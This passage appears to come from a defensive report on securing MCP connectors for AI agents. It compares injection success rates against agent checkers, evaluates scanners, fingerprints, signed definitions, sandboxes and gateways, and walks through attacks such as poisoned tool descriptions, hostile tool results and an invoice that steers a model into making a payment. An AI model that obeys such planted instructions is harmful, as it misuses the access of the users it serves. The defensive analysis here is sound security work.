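All 720 injection attempts against Claude Code failed with its checker on, but this is little evidence that the checker works, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex had more attacks to block. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

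Neither reviewer would notice a server that receives a perfectly reasonable call and then misuses it.

### Scanning connectors

A scanner checks a server for signs of danger, usually before anyone relies on it. Some scanners read only the tool descriptions, and others read the code.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It also had to start a server to examine it, so any malicious startup code ran before the scan finished. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read code and configuration files, did better. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code, but only two of the ten that put hostile text in their results. The 120 servers were built from a small set of parts, so a scanner that overlooked one part could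 miss several servers.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with 31 real MCP servers and recorded what happened when an agent used them. They tested Cisco's scanner with its pattern-matching rules, and Falco, a program that watches a computer for suspicious activity, with its default rules. They also trained detectors on records of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another machine.

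*VIPER-MCP* (2026) instead looks for accidental flaws in a server's code, then runs the server to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

| Check | Tested on | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | 120 malicious servers | 3% | Not measured |
| Cisco's pattern rules | 731 sessions with a successful attack, 1,140 without | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Falco's default rules | Sessions of all kinds | 100% | 100% |
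| King and colleagues' best detector | The same sessions as Cisco's rules | 98.1% | 2.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 130 flawed servers, 130 with no known flaw | 92.3% | 0% |
| Claude Code's checker | 52 real overreaching actions, 10,000 ordinary calls | 83% | 0.4% |

Cisco's rules flagged harmful and harmless sessions at almost the same rate, so their warnings barely helped tell the two apart. The rules looked for set phrases, which the researchers' hostile descriptions didn't use. The test was somewhat unfair to Cisco because it counted correct warnings about tampered servers as false alarms when the attack hadn't taken effect. It also left out the product's option to use a language model to judge descriptions.

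Falco's default rules flagged every session because they treat starting a shell or creating a hidden file as suspicious. That makes sense on an ordinary server, but coding agents do both all the time.

King and colleagues' detectors did far better, though they were trained on sessions from the same collection. They also classify a session only after it ends, so they can reveal a theft but not prevent it. They need a record of the server's system calls too, which a firm can't get when the server runs on someone else's machine.

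VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms among 130 servers, which is a good result, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.3%. It doesn't yet check for SQL injection, and it isn't meant to catch malicious servers whose code has no flaws.

Scanners that examine one tool at a time can also miss flaws that involve a sequence of tools, which made up 31% of the possible flaws that Zha and colleagues reported.

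### Fingerprints and signed definitions

A host can detect a changed description by storing a fingerprint, or hash, of the one that the user approved. Suppose the office manager's host stores one for the whole definition of `find_invoices`, including its name, description and arguments. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened:

| What the server does | Fingerprint | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
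| Offers the tool for the first time | 7c1e…40 | Stores the fingerprint after approval |
| Adds an instruction to the description to include the firm's bank balance in every search | b93a…d2 | Blocks the tool and asks for fresh approval |
| Keeps the original definition, but changes its code to copy every search to a stranger | 7c1e…40 | Allows the tool |

Checking the definition's fingerprint reveals the new instruction but not the copied searches, because the copying leaves the definition exactly as the manager approved it. The model behaves properly in that case, since the copying happens inside the server after an ordinary call.

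Of the 82 malicious server changes in King and colleagues' collection, 52 (63%) left the tool list identical to the original. The researchers wrote the changes by hand, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how often real attackers leave the list unchanged.

For a local connector, the firm can also store a fingerprint of the software package and use it to detect changes to the code, but someone would still have to read the new version to learn whether it was harmful. For a remote connector, the firm never receives the code, and the operator can change it without sending anyone an update.

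A fingerprint can't show that a description was safe to begin with. If the manager approved a poisoned one, the host will keep accepting it as long as it doesn't change. The fingerprint must also cover the descriptions of individual arguments, because those reach the model too. And because servers may offer different tools to different accounts, a fingerprint taken from one employee's account may not match another's.

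Signed definitions add proof of who wrote the text. In the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, a publisher signs each tool definition and gives it a version that can't be changed later. An impostor can copy the name and wording of the accounting company's tool but can't produce the company's signature. ETDI doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or if someone steals the publisher's signing key.

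Christian Schneider notes that ETDI isn't part of MCP's core specification. A host's developer can add fingerprints without anyone else's cooperation, but signatures are useful only once publishers supply them.

### Approved lists and sandboxes

A curated registry limits staff to servers that someone has reviewed. It defends well against lookalike names, such as Schneider's example "mcp-filesystern", in which "rn" passes for "m". It could also stop coding agents from installing abandoned packages from their training data, if the host blocks anything not on the list. The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects and applying the strictest available code review to MCP servers.

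Registry reviewers see a server at one moment, so they can miss harmful changes made later. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the early versions of postmark-mcp, a package that later copied users' emails.

A sandbox could stop the copied searches in the example if the connector runs on the firm's machine and the sandbox permits connections only to the accounting service. Schneider has found that teams often put a server in a container, a common type of sandbox, but let it contact any address on the internet. Such a server can still send data to a stranger.

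A sandbox at the firm does not contain a remote server's code, because that code runs on the operator's machine. It also does not prevent misuse of access that the connector needs, as when the WhatsApp connector sent stolen chats through its normal channel.

### Which parts of the system have few defenses

Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped 13 products and research prototypes against 49 attacks, sorted by the part of the system that could stop each attack first. For each part, this table gives the share of attacks that the best single defense covers, and the number of defenses that cover none:

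| Part of the system | Best coverage | Defenses covering none |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 5 of 13 |
| Host | 38% | 3 of 13 |
| Client | 36% | 5 of 13 |
| Server | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Network connection | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Registry and supply of packages | 100% | 4 of 13 |

The network connection has the fewest defenses, and the host is also poorly covered. None of the 13 defenses covers control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker diverts the agent into a different sequence of calls.

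The paper concludes that the registry layer is also neglected, which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers. ToolHive, a product for deploying and managing servers, covers every attack at that layer, and mcp-scan covers 83%. The paper's text also credits only one product with any protection for the network connection, but its table lists three.

The percentages also reflect what each defense is designed to cover, not how well it works. Rostamzadeh and colleagues count tool poisoning among the attacks that mcp-scan covers. In the 2025 test, ten servers had poisoned descriptions, but mcp-scan flagged only four servers in total.

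### What the NSA asks organizations to add

The NSA's recommendations are mostly ordinary security practice applied to connectors. MCP supports some of them partly and leaves the rest to the organization:

| Recommendation | What MCP provides | What the organization must add |
|---|---|---|
| Validate parameters | A description of the form each argument takes | Limits on size and value, and checks that the value suits the task |
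| Isolate tools | Advice to run local servers in a sandbox | The sandbox, with only the access each tool needs |
| Sign messages | Reliance on the connection's encryption | Signatures, expiry times and protection against repeated messages |
| Log activity | Basic guidance | A full record of calls, linked to alerts |
| Keep an inventory | A registry service that firms can use internally | Versions, patch history and scans for unapproved servers |

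Parameter validation has to check more than the form of the input. The NSA gives the example of a mathematical tool whose sums look valid while an attacker uses another parameter to make it open files. In the invoice example, MCP can specify that a payment amount is a number, but the firm would have to add the rule that the assistant can't pay more than $2,000. This rule would limit the damage from a hostile invoice, though a false bill for $1,900 would still pass.

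Signing messages protects them from alteration in transit, and an expiry time makes it harder for someone to capture a payment request and resend it later. Both ends must support the scheme, so a firm can add it to its own servers but not to a supplier's.

The NSA wants logs to record each call's inputs, the identities involved and, where possible, a hash of the result. With the hash, an investigator could later confirm that a server had returned a particular document, and the firm would not need to keep another copy of it. The Agentic AI Foundation lists MCP's own logging feature as proposed for deprecation and directs developers to general tools such as OpenTelemetry. Removing the feature would weaken security only slightly, because the server controls which messages it sends, and a hostile server is unlikely to report its own attack.

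An inventory goes out of date quickly. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and measured a turnover of 41.6% in three days. A firm's own servers are probably more stable, but the NSA still recommends scanning the network regularly and comparing each result with the last, partly because servers can change their network ports. These scans can miss a local server that exchanges messages with its host over standard input and output, since it may not open a port. Finding those servers requires checking employees' computers.

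### The case for and against a gateway

A gateway sits between clients and servers, where it checks identity, applies rules and keeps records. Without one, a firm whose staff use Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor has to set the same rules in three applications and combine three sets of logs, if all three provide them. A gateway also lets the firm check every description against a single store of fingerprints. If researchers report that a server has become malicious, an administrator can block it for everyone at once.

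A gateway can catch harmful connectors only when their traffic passes through it. Traffic to a local server started by an employee's code editor may bypass the gateway, and so may calls that go directly from an AI provider's data center to a remote connector.

The main objection to a gateway is that it often holds the credentials for every server behind it. An attacker who broke into it could reach the firm's accounts, email and personnel records together. Christian Schneider advises giving the gateway a separate, narrowly limited credential for each server, so that stealing one doesn't open the others. This reduces the damage from a partial break-in, but an attacker with full control of the gateway could still use every credential it holds. If the gateway failed, every connector that depends on it would also stop working.

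Gateways also have limited ability to judge what a call will do. A gateway that reads only the tool names in request headers could block a payment tool, but couldn't tell whether a payment was going to Hartley Joinery or to a criminal. If it also reads request bodies, it can check the payee and the amount, but it then handles the firm's private data. The NSA describes proxies that can interpret MCP traffic as limited and "still maturing", and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

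A gateway that reads everything sent to the server may still approve a payment that the model requests because of malicious instructions in an invoice. The server is on the approved list, the fingerprint matches, the token permits payments and the amount is under the limit. The manager asked only about due dates, but the gateway doesn't have that question. The host does, so it can more easily detect that the manager didn't ask for a payment.

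A gateway is therefore more useful for control and record-keeping than for detecting attacks. A firm with hundreds of employees and dozens of connectors has good reason to want one. An office with three connectors would gain little and have another store of credentials to protect. It might do better to have its accounting service require a second person's approval before paying any new bank account.
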